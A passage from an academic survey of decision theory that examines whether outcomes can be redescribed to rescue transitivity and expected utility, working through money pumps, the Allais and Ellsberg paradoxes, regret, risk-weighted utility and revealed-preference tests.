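Following Bermúdez, Filipović illustrates the problem with a changed version of Maurice's story, in which Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. Should "home, feeling silly" count as a separate outcome? If it counts because feeling silly would spoil his evening, then Herb could say that his Fiat shares would annoy him whenever he remembered Volkswagen. If it doesn't count, Maurice might wonder why he must ignore something that will spoil his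 evening. Filipović thinks Broome would need a list of the feelings that count.

Readers disagree about how Broome's rule applies even to the original story about Maurice. Filipović thinks the rule lets Maurice count "home" as two different outcomes if staying there really is cowardly, while Mamou takes it to imply that the two home outcomes are identical. They can't settle this from the rule's wording, because they would first have to agree on whether it is reasonable to mind being a coward.

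But the rule isn't hopelessly circular, because Broome has a separate theory of what makes outcomes good, and most of us can judge some preferences without any decision theory. Bermúdez's objection shows that the rule depends on such judgements, so it can't be used to derive them.

### Preferences that nobody could act on

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier wanted decision theory to serve as a Humean theory of practical rationality, so he needed a limit that relied only on the agent's own preferences. To get one, he included preferences between options that nobody could ever choose between.

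Transitivity requires Maurice to prefer staying home without cowardice to going mountaineering, although he can never face that choice. He can imagine that staying home would not be cowardly and ask himself which he would prefer. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

Savage's theory already relies on something similar to this test, which may seem odd because it involves imagining impossible choices. The theory includes constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, such as one that gives the picnicker a refreshing swim whether or not there is any water.

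Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed home. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she needn't prefer home to mountaineering under any circumstances, so she fails the test that he passes.

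Dreier could reply that Mauricette needs a different test. Her reasons divide "Rome" into different outcomes but do not divide "home", so the question should be whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and thinks it is too demanding, because people would have to check every comparison between the divided outcomes. With three options offered in pairs, each option splits into two outcomes, which gives fifteen comparisons, twelve of which no one could face in practice. With ten options, there are 3,960 impossible comparisons. However, Mauricette has to check only the comparisons that her own reasons suggest.

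Herb is a harder case for Dreier. He has to prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and also to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". Filipović sees no reason why Herb shouldn't have these preferences, and complains that adding them does not make his actual preferences less circular. That is true if Herb's hatreds are sincere, and he will then pass Dreier's test. But if he wants only a higher return, he will admit that the two Fiat outcomes are equally good, and he will fail it.

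Baccelli and Mongin point out that an agent's actual preferences can be hard to discover. An economist has to know whether she draws the distinction he has in mind and whether she ranks the outcomes as he expects. The guest with the cake may know which slice good manners require and not care. Still, they think the rule based on actual preferences is the best of the three they discuss. When the economist can't ask the agent, they would let him fall back on Broome's rule if her choice has an obvious explanation, as it does for the visitor who discovers that her host has cocaine.

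### Properties the agent cares about

Pettit's rule starts from the reasons people have for wanting things. In Mamou's example, John would like to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. The same outing attracts him for one reason and puts him off for another. Pettit thought that decision theory leaves out these reasons, and that we need our everyday understanding of people to tell when two options are the same.

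Maurice may split "home" under this rule because cowardice is a property he wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the rule is distinct from Dreier's. They argue that the properties an agent cares about are her reasons for her preferences, so both rules should lead to the same splits.

Properties, though, have the advantage of turning up in other choices. If Maurice hates being a coward, he should also dislike backing away from a high diving board while his friends watch. But being bought instead of a Volkswagen share hardly matters in any other choice. This suggests banning properties defined only by the alternative.

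Filipović thinks such a ban would be easy to evade. Suppose Herb expects Fiat to do worse than Volkswagen because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This reason concerns history and not just what else is on sale, but it affects only one of his three comparisons.

However, if Herb's reasons are forecasts of returns, his beliefs are inconsistent. Returns are numbers, so Fiat can't be expected to earn more than Renault, Renault more than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen more than Fiat. Even Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. But if Herb finds an Italian share distasteful beside a German one, he isn't forecasting anything, and Pettit's rule lets him split "Fiat" into different outcomes.

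### Can a Humean accept any limit?

Broome thought the need for limits refuted moderate Humeanism, the view that preferences can be irrational only in combination. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he described two constraints that moderate Humeans accept. The first is consistency, which includes transitivity. The second, about means and ends, is that it is irrational to prefer B to A if you prefer A's result to B's and have no preference between A and B for their own sake.

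If Herb takes the share with the lower return, he can defend his choice by saying that he dislikes the other share for its own sake. If his preferences among the shares are circular, he can likewise defend them by saying that the two Fiat outcomes are different.

We could stop him only by forbidding him to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other. That would mean condemning a single preference, so Broome concluded that a Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

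Mamou replies that Broome has confused two stages of a decision. First, someone describes the problem, implying that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Decision theory applies only after that. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, there are four outcomes and he is consistent. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. On this view, moderate Humeanism applies only to the second stage, so it doesn't prevent anyone from limiting descriptions at the first.

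Mamou wants to keep the stages separate because otherwise we could always blame the description instead of the decision. He cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people:

| Choice | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 people are saved | ⅓ chance that all 600 are saved, ⅔ chance that nobody is |
| Second | 400 people die | ⅓ chance that nobody dies, ⅔ chance that all 600 do |

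The two choices differ only in wording, but people usually take the certain option in the first and the risky one in the second. This is inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome for them. Most people would presumably agree that the two are the same once someone pointed it out.

People may value two descriptions of the same event differently even after someone points out that the event is the same. In an example of Frederic Schick's that Buchak recounts, a surgeon operating on a murderer gives "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" different utilities. We may have to treat these as two outcomes to predict what she will do, but we may want to count them as one when judging whether her preferences make sense. Bermúdez concluded that no single rule could serve both purposes.

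Jeffrey's theory doesn't remove the need for such rules, even though it makes the value of a proposition independent of how finely we divide it. Suppose Maurice assigns a utility of 9 to staying home without cowardice, 1 to staying home with cowardice, 6 to Rome and 3 to mountaineering. If he thinks staying home is equally likely to be cowardly or not, its value is ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5, so he ranks Rome first, home second and mountaineering third. But this is his ranking before he knows what the alternative is. When he chooses, he knows the alternative, and as Mamou recognises, we still have to decide whether to include that alternative in the outcome.

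Mamou's reply only moves Broome's problem to the first stage. Mamou says that we need a separate theory of representation to determine which descriptions are acceptable, and concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there. Someone would still have to decide whether Herb's second Fiat outcome is allowed. Mamou does show that decision theory, as people normally apply it, isn't empty, because it has definite consequences once someone has described the problem. That leaves open whether a Humean can limit which descriptions are acceptable.

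### Limits from inside and outside

Filipović argues that every possible limit faces a dilemma. It must come either from what the agent cares about or from somewhere else.

If the rule comes from the agent, it will permit nearly everything. Someone with circular preferences ranks an option higher in one comparison than in another, usually for a reason. If her reasons also decide how the outcomes are divided, the same concerns shape both the descriptions and the ranking, so the two will rarely conflict. Filipović thinks this is true of Mamou's assumption too, because the other share on sale matters a great deal to Herb.

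A limit that comes from outside can exclude Herb's split only with a further theory of which differences are worth caring about. Such a theory probably couldn't be as general as a rule of consistency. What counts as cowardly varies between cultures, so two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, and only one of them would be rational.

Filipović adds that an outside limit makes transitivity harder to defend. Many people find it obvious that preferences should be transitive, but this is much less obvious if they must be transitive under a "correct" description that leaves out things the agent cares about, since following that requirement may get her less of what she wants.

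In 2020, Roberto Fumagalli defended redescription against the charges that it makes decision theory trivial and unfalsifiable, demands too much of decision theorists, and undermines the theory's coherence. He also compared several criteria for distinguishing options. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers and those of Broome and Mamou on rational choice, so he doesn't treat Fumagalli's as a separate solution.

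The first half of the dilemma seems slightly overstated. A limit based on the agent's concerns can still correct people who, like Savage, find on reflection that they had no reason for one of their preferences. But it can't show that Herb is irrational if he has thought about his hatreds and stands by them.

### Money pumps

One way to avoid this dispute would be to show that people like Herb lose money. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with circular preferences poorer and otherwise no better off. For example, the collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she paid thirty cents to get her own stamp back.

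That particular series of trades fails if she can foresee it. She pays ten cents to swap A for C, which she prefers, and then refuses to trade again because she knows she would end up with A.

A cleverer dealer can still get money from her. He plans up to three offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one. The first is that she keeps A and pays him ten cents to go away. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A. She reasons backwards:

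1. At the last offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
2. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B.
3. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between B and A less ten cents. If ten cents is too little to change her preference for A, she pays.

She has paid to keep a stamp that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

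But she might care about that. She can prefer A less ten cents to B in an ordinary choice, but prefer B to "A less ten cents, when I could have kept A for nothing". If the two ways of ending up with A less ten cents are different outcomes, she refuses to pay and the money pump fails. To make it work again, we need a rule like Gustafsson's and an argument that rationality requires her to be indifferent between paying for A when she could have kept it for nothing and paying for it when she couldn't. Even if that requirement is reasonable, it constrains a single preference, so a moderate Humean can't use it to escape Broome's argument.

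Maurice has the opposite problem, because a dealer can profit from him even though his preferences over the finer outcomes are transitive. Using the same utilities as before and leaving out the small payments, the trades go like this:

| What happens | What Maurice has | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| He starts with a mountaineering trip | mountaineering | 3 |
| He pays to swap it for Rome | Rome | 6 |
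| He pays to stay at home instead | home, without cowardice | 9 |
| The dealer offers him mountaineering | home, with cowardice | 1 |
| He pays to accept | mountaineering | 3 |

Maurice has made three payments and is back where he started. The dealer counts "home" as the same outcome before and after his last offer, but for Maurice the offer itself reduced the value of home from 9 to 1. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and denies that the loss is evidence of irrationality. Filipović replies that the dealer hasn't cheated, since he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If transitive preferences can't protect Maurice from such trades, wanting to avoid the trades is no reason to have transitive preferences.

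Both points seem right. Maurice's loss doesn't show that he is irrational, but then the collector's loss doesn't show that she is either, unless she and the dealer agree on what counts as getting the same stamp back.

Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, uses this against Mamou. If a description has to include everything that matters to the agent, money pumps no longer provide a good argument for transitivity. If we restrict the description so that they do, we have to accept Broome's conclusion. In his later article, Filipović extends the point to any description finer than the goods being traded. He also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who broke the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped, though that may only mean that dealers who would exploit them are rare.

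### Transitivity in some domains only

Filipović proposes to stop splitting outcomes in this way and accept that transitivity isn't a universal requirement. Outcomes would be things that people can choose or exchange regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 would still be different outcomes, because the difference doesn't depend on what else was available. But "home" would be a single outcome, and Maurice's preferences would be both intransitive and rational.

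Maurice would then need some other way to choose. Filipović mentions the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a rule of choice by how well it performs in a particular environment. One rule is to consider the options one at a time and take the first acceptable one, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he takes the first one he is offered and doesn't cycle among them.

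This stops dealers from exploiting him, but it does so by ignoring one of the preferences that formed the circle, so it may not give him what he wants. If his host suggests staying at home and then mentions mountaineering, following the rule means staying at home, which he would consider cowardly.

Filipović also has to say where transitivity applies. He suggests that people may have intransitive preferences when different considerations matter in different comparisons. But that is true of nearly everyone with circular preferences, including Herb, who dislikes Italian shares when comparing them with German ones. To criticise Herb and excuse Maurice, Filipović would need to say which considerations are good enough, which is the kind of further theory he thought Broome would need. He admits that his proposal is only a sketch.

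### Acting well on odd desires

Schwarz rejects limits on redescription because he thinks they misdescribe people with unreasonable desires. Suppose a man would pay an extra pound for an even-numbered raffle ticket. He knows that every ticket has the same chance of winning, and he has no further reason for wanting an even number. Suppose too that rationality requires him to be indifferent between even and odd tickets.

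Under Broome's rule or Gustafsson's, the even and odd tickets are then the same outcome and must have the same utility. The man pays an extra pound for the even ticket, so he chooses an option with a lower utility and seems to be acting against his own desires. But he wants an even number more than he wants the pound, and he gets one. Schwarz would give the even ticket a higher utility, say that the man acted correctly given his desires, and criticise him for wanting an even number.

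Schwarz still thinks a systematic theory should specify what outcomes are. They could be complete possible worlds or, in an approach he takes from David Lewis, propositions that each settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. Either way, the even and odd tickets remain different outcomes, however silly the man's preference.

This seems a better account of the man than Broome's rule gives. It predicts that he will pay the pound, and it identifies what someone would have to discuss with him to change his mind. He has not miscalculated, so telling him that he has would not help.

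## Regret and risk as tests of redescription

Few people would pay extra for an even-numbered raffle ticket, but nearly everyone has regretted a choice. Regret is also a common explanation for the best-known problem in expected utility theory, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Economists have developed fairly detailed theories of regret, so we can check whether adding "with regret" to the description of an outcome explains people's choices or only makes them look consistent.

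### The Allais paradox

Allais imagined someone facing two choices. She first chooses between 100 million francs for certain (A) and a gamble (B) with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million (C) and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million (D). An urn of 100 numbered balls could settle all four, with these prizes in millions of francs:

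| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people would choose A and D. No utility function u over money fits both choices, as we can see by subtracting what the two gambles in each pair have in common:

- A over B requires 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).
- D over C requires 0.11 × u(100) < 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).

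The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B have the same prize on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven balls, A matches C and B matches D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

Savage thought that people who choose A and D are making a mistake they should correct, but Allais thought they could be reasonable. He argued that A offers a fortune for certain, whereas C and D will both probably pay nothing, so someone choosing between C and D may as well try for the larger prize. He also argued that a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing stands out in B but hardly matters in D, where getting nothing was already the likely result.

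### Nothing with regret

If ball 11 comes up, she gets nothing whether she chose B or D, but with B she knows she gave up a certain 100 million, while with D she has lost a gamble she expected to lose. The usual defence of expected utility theory therefore counts these as two different outcomes, "nothing with regret" and "nothing without regret".

Suppose that 100 million has a utility of 100 for her, 500 million has 150, and getting nothing without regret has 0. D is then worth 15 and C is worth 11, so she prefers D. A is worth 100 and B would be worth 104 without the regret, so she prefers A if the regret lowers the utility of getting nothing by more than 400. B and D now have different outcomes on ball 11, so the sure-thing principle holds vacuously, as contraction consistency did in Sen's examples.

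Baccelli and Mongin complain that this description is incomplete. Someone who takes A may also regret it if one of the first ten balls comes up, because B would have paid 500 million. Someone who takes D and sees ball 11 has missed the 100 million that C would have paid. Baccelli and Mongin propose to test the rescue by developing it into a full theory of regret, then checking whether the theory produces the Allais choices and keeps the sure-thing principle.

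The first rule is minimax regret. For each ball, an option's regret is the utility of the best prize available with that ball minus the utility of the option's own prize. The agent picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. With the utilities above, A's greatest regret is 50, on balls 1 to 10, and B's is 100, on ball 11, so she takes A. But C's greatest regret is also 50 and D's is also 100, so she takes C.

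The rule keeps the sure-thing principle but doesn't produce the Allais choices. It ignores probabilities, but including them wouldn't help. In 1982 the decision theorist David Bell proposed a theory that averages the regrets but still compares the options ball by ball. On balls 12 to 100 the two options in each pair pay the same, so there is nothing to regret, and on the other balls the two pairs are identical. The difference between "nothing with regret" and "nothing without regret" disappears once we define regret and apply the definition to every ball, although it was plausible as a label.

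### Separate draws

A theory of regret can predict the Allais choices if each gamble has its own draw, as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden assumed in 1982. Someone who takes B and wins nothing would certainly have won 100 million with A, whereas someone who takes D and wins nothing would have had only an 11 per cent chance of winning that with C, because C has a separate draw.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply this idea to a version of the paradox that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Following Bell, the utility of getting y dollars when the other option would have paid z is

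y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

where λ measures how strongly the agent feels regret. If λ is 0.003 and the draws are separate, the expected utilities are as follows:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 2,985 |
| 80 per cent chance of $4,000 | 1,580 |
| 20 per cent chance of $4,000 | −820 |
| 25 per cent chance of $3,000 | −23,664 |

The formula produces both choices, but the regret is extreme. Getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 feels like losing about $163,000. A slightly lower λ gives the same choices with less regret.

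The regret explanation can be tested by telling people that a single draw will settle both gambles in a pair, and that any draw that wins the less likely gamble also wins the more likely one, as with Allais's urn. Regret then gives them no reason to reverse their preference.

In this theory, an outcome includes what every option would have paid. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over such outcomes can satisfy all the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, including independence. Independence requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. It rules out the common choices when outcomes are just sums of money. It doesn't rule them out under the finer description, because each outcome also records which option the agent chose, so the mixtures no longer have a common part. The theory therefore produces the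 common choices and satisfies independence, but independence doesn't link one choice with the other.

Choices that satisfy the axioms in this way can also look absurd. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined someone choosing between two games of Russian roulette, with a ⅙ and a ⅐ chance of death. He gains 1 unit of utility if he picks the first game and survives when the second would have killed him, but only half a unit in the reverse case. If the games are independent, his expected utility is ⅚ × ⅐ = 5/42 for the first and ½ × 6/7 × ⅙ = 3/42 for the second, so he picks the more dangerous one. Koch and colleagues reply that the same utilities could suit a judge who thinks it is worse to cause a crime by imposing bail than to fail to prevent one. That seems right, but it means that we can't use the axioms to determine which of the two is unreasonable.

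Preferences among the plain gambles can also be circular. Suppose three gambles each pay one of three amounts with equal probability:

| Gamble | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| First | $2, $4, $9 |
| Second | $1, $6, $8 |
| Third | $3, $5, $7 |

All three gambles pay $5 on average. Someone who only wants to do better than the alternative should prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, because each preferred gamble has a 5/9 chance of paying more. Her preferences are not circular if each outcome includes what she might have won instead, because that changes with each pair. Koch and colleagues also restate a theorem about agents who use the same utilities for every pair of gambles. According to the theorem, these agents are guaranteed to avoid circular choices, however the draws are connected, only if regret does not affect what they choose.

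### Disappointment

Disappointment, unlike regret, depends on how a prize compares with the other prizes in the same gamble. In another of Bell's theories, which Baccelli and Mongin simplify, winning less than the gamble's average gain reduces the prize's utility. B's average gain is 0.10 × 500 + 0.89 × 100 = 139 million, and D's is 0.10 × 500 = 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B.

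Baccelli and Mongin judge each gamble by its worst result and conclude that the agent chooses A and D. This seems to be a slip, because C's average gain is only 11 million, which makes its worst result less disappointing than D's. But the theory can produce the choices if the agent averages over all the results. For example, suppose that disappointment costs her the square root of the shortfall in millions:

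| Gamble | Average gain | Expected utility without disappointment | Expected utility with disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 139 | 104 | 98.3 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 8.0 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 8.6 |

She now chooses A and D. Nearly all of B's penalty comes from balls 12 to 100, on which she wins 100 million after expecting 139 million. The usual redescription changes only the outcome for ball 11, which contributes very little to the penalty.

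The disappointment theory breaks the sure-thing principle over money. Changing the prize on balls 12 to 100 from 100 million to nothing turns B into D and makes getting nothing on ball 11 less disappointing. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a developed theory can keep the principle, as regret does with a single draw, or produce the Allais choices, as disappointment does, but not both.

A defender could include the disappointment in the description of the outcome. "Nothing, after expecting 139 million" and "nothing, after expecting 50 million" would then be different outcomes, and Bell's theory would become expected utility theory applied to more finely described outcomes. Mongin and Baccelli think that feelings belong in the evaluation of an outcome rather than its description, and that a theory built on such descriptions would be "utterly unpractical". Schwarz would rather keep the expected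 utility rule and restrict the utility function, though he accepts that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

Both versions make the same predictions, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. In both, the formula for disappointment explains people's choices, and unlike a label for ball 11, it also applies to new gambles. But if we include disappointment in the outcomes, we avoid violating the sure-thing principle only because it no longer applies.

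Mongin and Baccelli also object to the rescue on grounds of timing. Suppose the gambles have two stages. There is an 89 per cent chance that the first stage settles everything, paying 100 million in B and nothing in D. Otherwise the agent gets a ticket with a 10/11 chance of 500 million. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, this is equivalent to a single draw. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why an agent who gets the ticket and loses should feel worse in B than in D, since the first stage is over and she has missed the same 500 million. This is persuasive about disappointment but less so about regret, because someone who turned down a guaranteed 100 million may still regret it at the second stage, just as Machina's mother still cares that Ben has already had his chance.

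### The Ellsberg paradox

Daniel Ellsberg published a related problem in 1961. In a simple version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is either black or yellow. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If a yellow ball comes up, the first two bets both lose and the last two both win, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. No probabilities fit them either, because the first preference suggests that red is more likely than black and the second suggests the opposite.

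Redescription does better here if we also redescribe the states of the world. We can number the balls, with ball 1 red, and separate the question of which number comes up from the question of what colours balls 2 and 3 are. Second-order expected utility theories treat these two kinds of uncertainty differently. They calculate a bet's expected utility for each possible urn, apply a curve to the results, and average them. Suppose that winning has a utility of 1, each number is equally likely, each of the four possible urns is equally likely, and the curve is a square root:

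| Bet | Chance of winning with each urn | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| Red | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.58 |
| Black | ⅔, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.49 |
| Red or yellow | ⅓, ⅔, ⅔, 1 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 0.82 |

The theory implies both of the common preferences, and the outcomes are still just sums of money. The sure-thing principle applies to each kind of uncertainty separately, where it has real consequences, but fails for the two together. Baccelli and Mongin therefore consider this their most successful case, although it changes the theory as well as the description. A year earlier they had judged it more harshly because it still departs from expected utility theory.

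Redescribing the outcomes gives less stable results. Bradley adds the chance of winning the bet to each prize, and the principle then holds vacuously. Mongin and Baccelli prefer to add the chance of drawing a ball of that colour from that urn, and the principle is then violated again.

### Weighing the whole gamble

Someone might dislike risk without expecting to feel regret or disappointment. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* defends a theory for such people, risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst prize, then add the increase in utility from each prize to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least the better prize. Suppose Rhoda's weight is the square of the probability. A coin toss for 100 units of utility or nothing is then worth (½)² × 100 = 25 to her, although its expected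 utility is 50.

She also makes the Allais choices, with the same utilities as before:

- A is worth 100, and B is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 50 = 98.5.
- C is worth 0.11² × 100 = 1.2, and D is worth 0.10² × 150 = 1.5.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object to Buchak's theory that money is itself a gamble over further outcomes. Suppose 100 million francs is equally likely to lead to a life worth 50 or a life worth 150, while 500 million always leads to one worth 150. The average utilities haven't changed, so an expected utility maximiser would choose as before. But A is now worth 50 + 0.5² × 100 = 75 to Rhoda, and B is worth 0.99² × 50 + 0.545² × 100 = 78.7, so she takes B. She still takes D in the second choice, so her choices no longer show the Allais pattern. Buchak gave two replies in *Replies to Commentators*, and Thoma and Weisberg found technical and philosophical problems with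 both in *No escape from Allais* (2019). Buchak's theory therefore also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

Pettigrew (2015) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility theory can accommodate all of Rhoda's preferences. He is partly motivated by the fact that her valuations are poor estimates. Suppose one bet pays her 100 if a coin lands heads, and another pays her 100 if it lands tails. She values each at 25, so however the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250. If she valued each at 50, they would add up to only 5,000. Buchak replies that this is a fact about Rhoda's estimates and doesn't lead Rhoda to choose an option that does worse whatever happens.

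Pettigrew wants to keep Rhoda's choices but change what the utilities are about. They would attach to a prize together with the gamble it came from. Consider a gamble with prizes worth 3, 5 and 6, and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Rhoda values it at 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. Pettigrew multiplies each prize's utility by the weight it receives in her valuation, divided by its probability:

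| Utility of the prize for certain | Multiplier | Utility as part of this gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1² − 0.7²) ÷ 0.3 = 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | (0.7² − 0.4²) ÷ 0.3 = 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.4² ÷ 0.4 = 0.4 | 2.4 |

The ordinary expected utility of the gamble is now 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 4.14, exactly Rhoda's value.

Buchak had objected that earlier redescriptions of this kind, like menu tags, were compatible with almost any utilities and probabilities. Pettigrew's multipliers prevent this because they fix the utility of each more finely described outcome once we know Rhoda's weights, her probabilities and how much she values getting the prize for certain. Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

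Buchak also objected that utilities should attach to ends, while Pettigrew's outcomes combine ends with means. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), an early version of his argument, replies that people can reasonably care about means too. For example, someone may think it worse to kill a prisoner herself than for a firing squad to kill him, although he dies either way.

Buchak has a stronger reply, which concerns the finer utilities themselves. By these numbers, Rhoda ranks the best prize in the gamble below the worst. And moving the zero of the original scale, by subtracting the same amount from each utility, leaves her preferences unchanged but changes the order of the finer utilities:

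| Original utilities | Finer utilities |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 |

If Rhoda has any definite ranking of the finer outcomes, these numbers can't represent it. Buchak thinks they mix how much Rhoda values a prize with how much she minds risk.

We could keep the order stable by instead subtracting the same risk penalty from the utility of every prize in a gamble. The penalty would be the gamble's expected utility minus Rhoda's value for it. Here that is 4.8 − 4.14 = 0.66, so the finer utilities are 2.34, 4.34 and 5.34, and their probability-weighted average is 4.14. Better prizes still have higher utilities, and moving the zero of the scale shifts all the numbers equally. So Buchak's reply defeats Pettigrew's formula but doesn't rule out every redescription. However, we can't calculate the penalty until we have valued the gamble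 by Buchak's rule, so all the predictions still come from her theory.

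## What utility maximisation rules out once its objects are fixed

If we settle what the outcomes are before looking at anyone's choices, we can't later remove an inconsistency in those choices by splitting an outcome in two. Economists who study purchases usually work this way. They assign utilities to baskets of goods and leave out even the prices.

### Two shopping trips

Suppose Clara buys only rice and beans. The prices are reversed between her two trips:

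| Trip | Price per kilo | Clara buys | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | rice £2, beans £1 | 4 kilos of rice, 2 of beans | £10 | £8 |
| Second | rice £1, beans £2 | 2 kilos of rice, 4 of beans | £10 | £8 |

If Clara always prefers more food to less, no utility function over baskets fits these purchases. On each trip, she could have bought the other trip's basket and spent the remaining £2 on more rice and beans. The basket she chose must therefore have a higher utility than the other, which cannot be true of both baskets.

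We have to assume that the consumer prefers more to less, because if she were indifferent between all baskets, any purchases would be consistent with her preferences. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) uses a weaker assumption, local non-satiation, which means that whatever the basket, some small change would improve it.

The general test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Purchases violate GARP if they include a chain of baskets in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Clara's two baskets form such a chain.

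In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that utility maximisation has no consequences for a finite record of purchases beyond the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If the record satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. (A concave function gives a mixture of two baskets at least the average of their utilities.) Any record that fits a locally non-satiated preference therefore also fits a concave function, so we can never learn from such a record that a shopper's utility function isn't concave.

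Afriat's theorem also gives a recipe for the function. For each trip t, we look for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra pound on that trip. The utility of a basket is then the smallest value, over all the trips, of

uₜ + λₜ × (cost of the basket at trip t's prices − amount spent on trip t).

Anything the shopper could have afforded on trip t costs no more than she spent, so its utility can't be above uₜ. The basket she bought must have a utility of exactly uₜ, and this is true if, for any two trips s and t,

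uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at trip t's prices − amount spent on trip t).

The hard part of the proof is showing that suitable numbers exist whenever the record satisfies GARP. No such numbers exist for Clara's record, because they would have to satisfy u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, which would make each utility lower than the other.

But suppose Clara had bought the same two baskets on the opposite trips, so that she bought more of whatever was cheaper. Each basket would have cost £8 when the other cost £10. If we set both utility levels to 8 and both λs to 1, the recipe gives

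utility = the smaller of (2 × rice + beans) and (rice + 2 × beans).

Both baskets have a utility of 8, and nothing else she could have bought for £8 on either trip has more.

Clara's original purchases also become consistent if we include the prices in the outcomes. "Four kilos of rice and two of beans, when rice is expensive" is then a different outcome from the same basket when rice is cheap. Perhaps Clara likes to serve her guests more of whatever costs more. If the prices are never the same on two trips, every record of purchases passes the test, just as every pattern of choice did when outcomes were tagged with their menus.

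Some ways of including money don't have this effect. Dziewulski and colleagues also discuss a model where the amount spent is part of the utility function. Suppose Clara cares about both the basket and the amount she spends, and would always rather spend less. She paid £10 on each trip. On the second trip she could have bought the first basket for £8, so the second trip must have gone better for her than the first. But on the first trip she could have bought the second basket for £8, so the first trip must have gone better than the second. Her purchases are still inconsistent because we have assumed that she prefers to spend less.

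### How demanding is the test?

Two trips are a weak test. Suppose a shopper spends £10 on each trip and chooses at random, so that she is equally likely to buy any amount of the dearer good from nothing to 5 kilos. She violates GARP only if she buys more than 3⅓ kilos of the dearer good both times. The probability of that is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, so she passes 89 per cent of the time. With eleven trips at each set of prices, she passes only if, for at least one set, she never buys more than 3⅓ kilos of the dearer good. The probability of that is about 2 per cent.

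A few careless purchases can also make someone fail a long test, so economists usually measure how badly a record fails. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe four measures, which give these scores for Clara:

| Measure | What it measures | Clara's score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | How much of each budget we can keep while removing all the violations | 80% |
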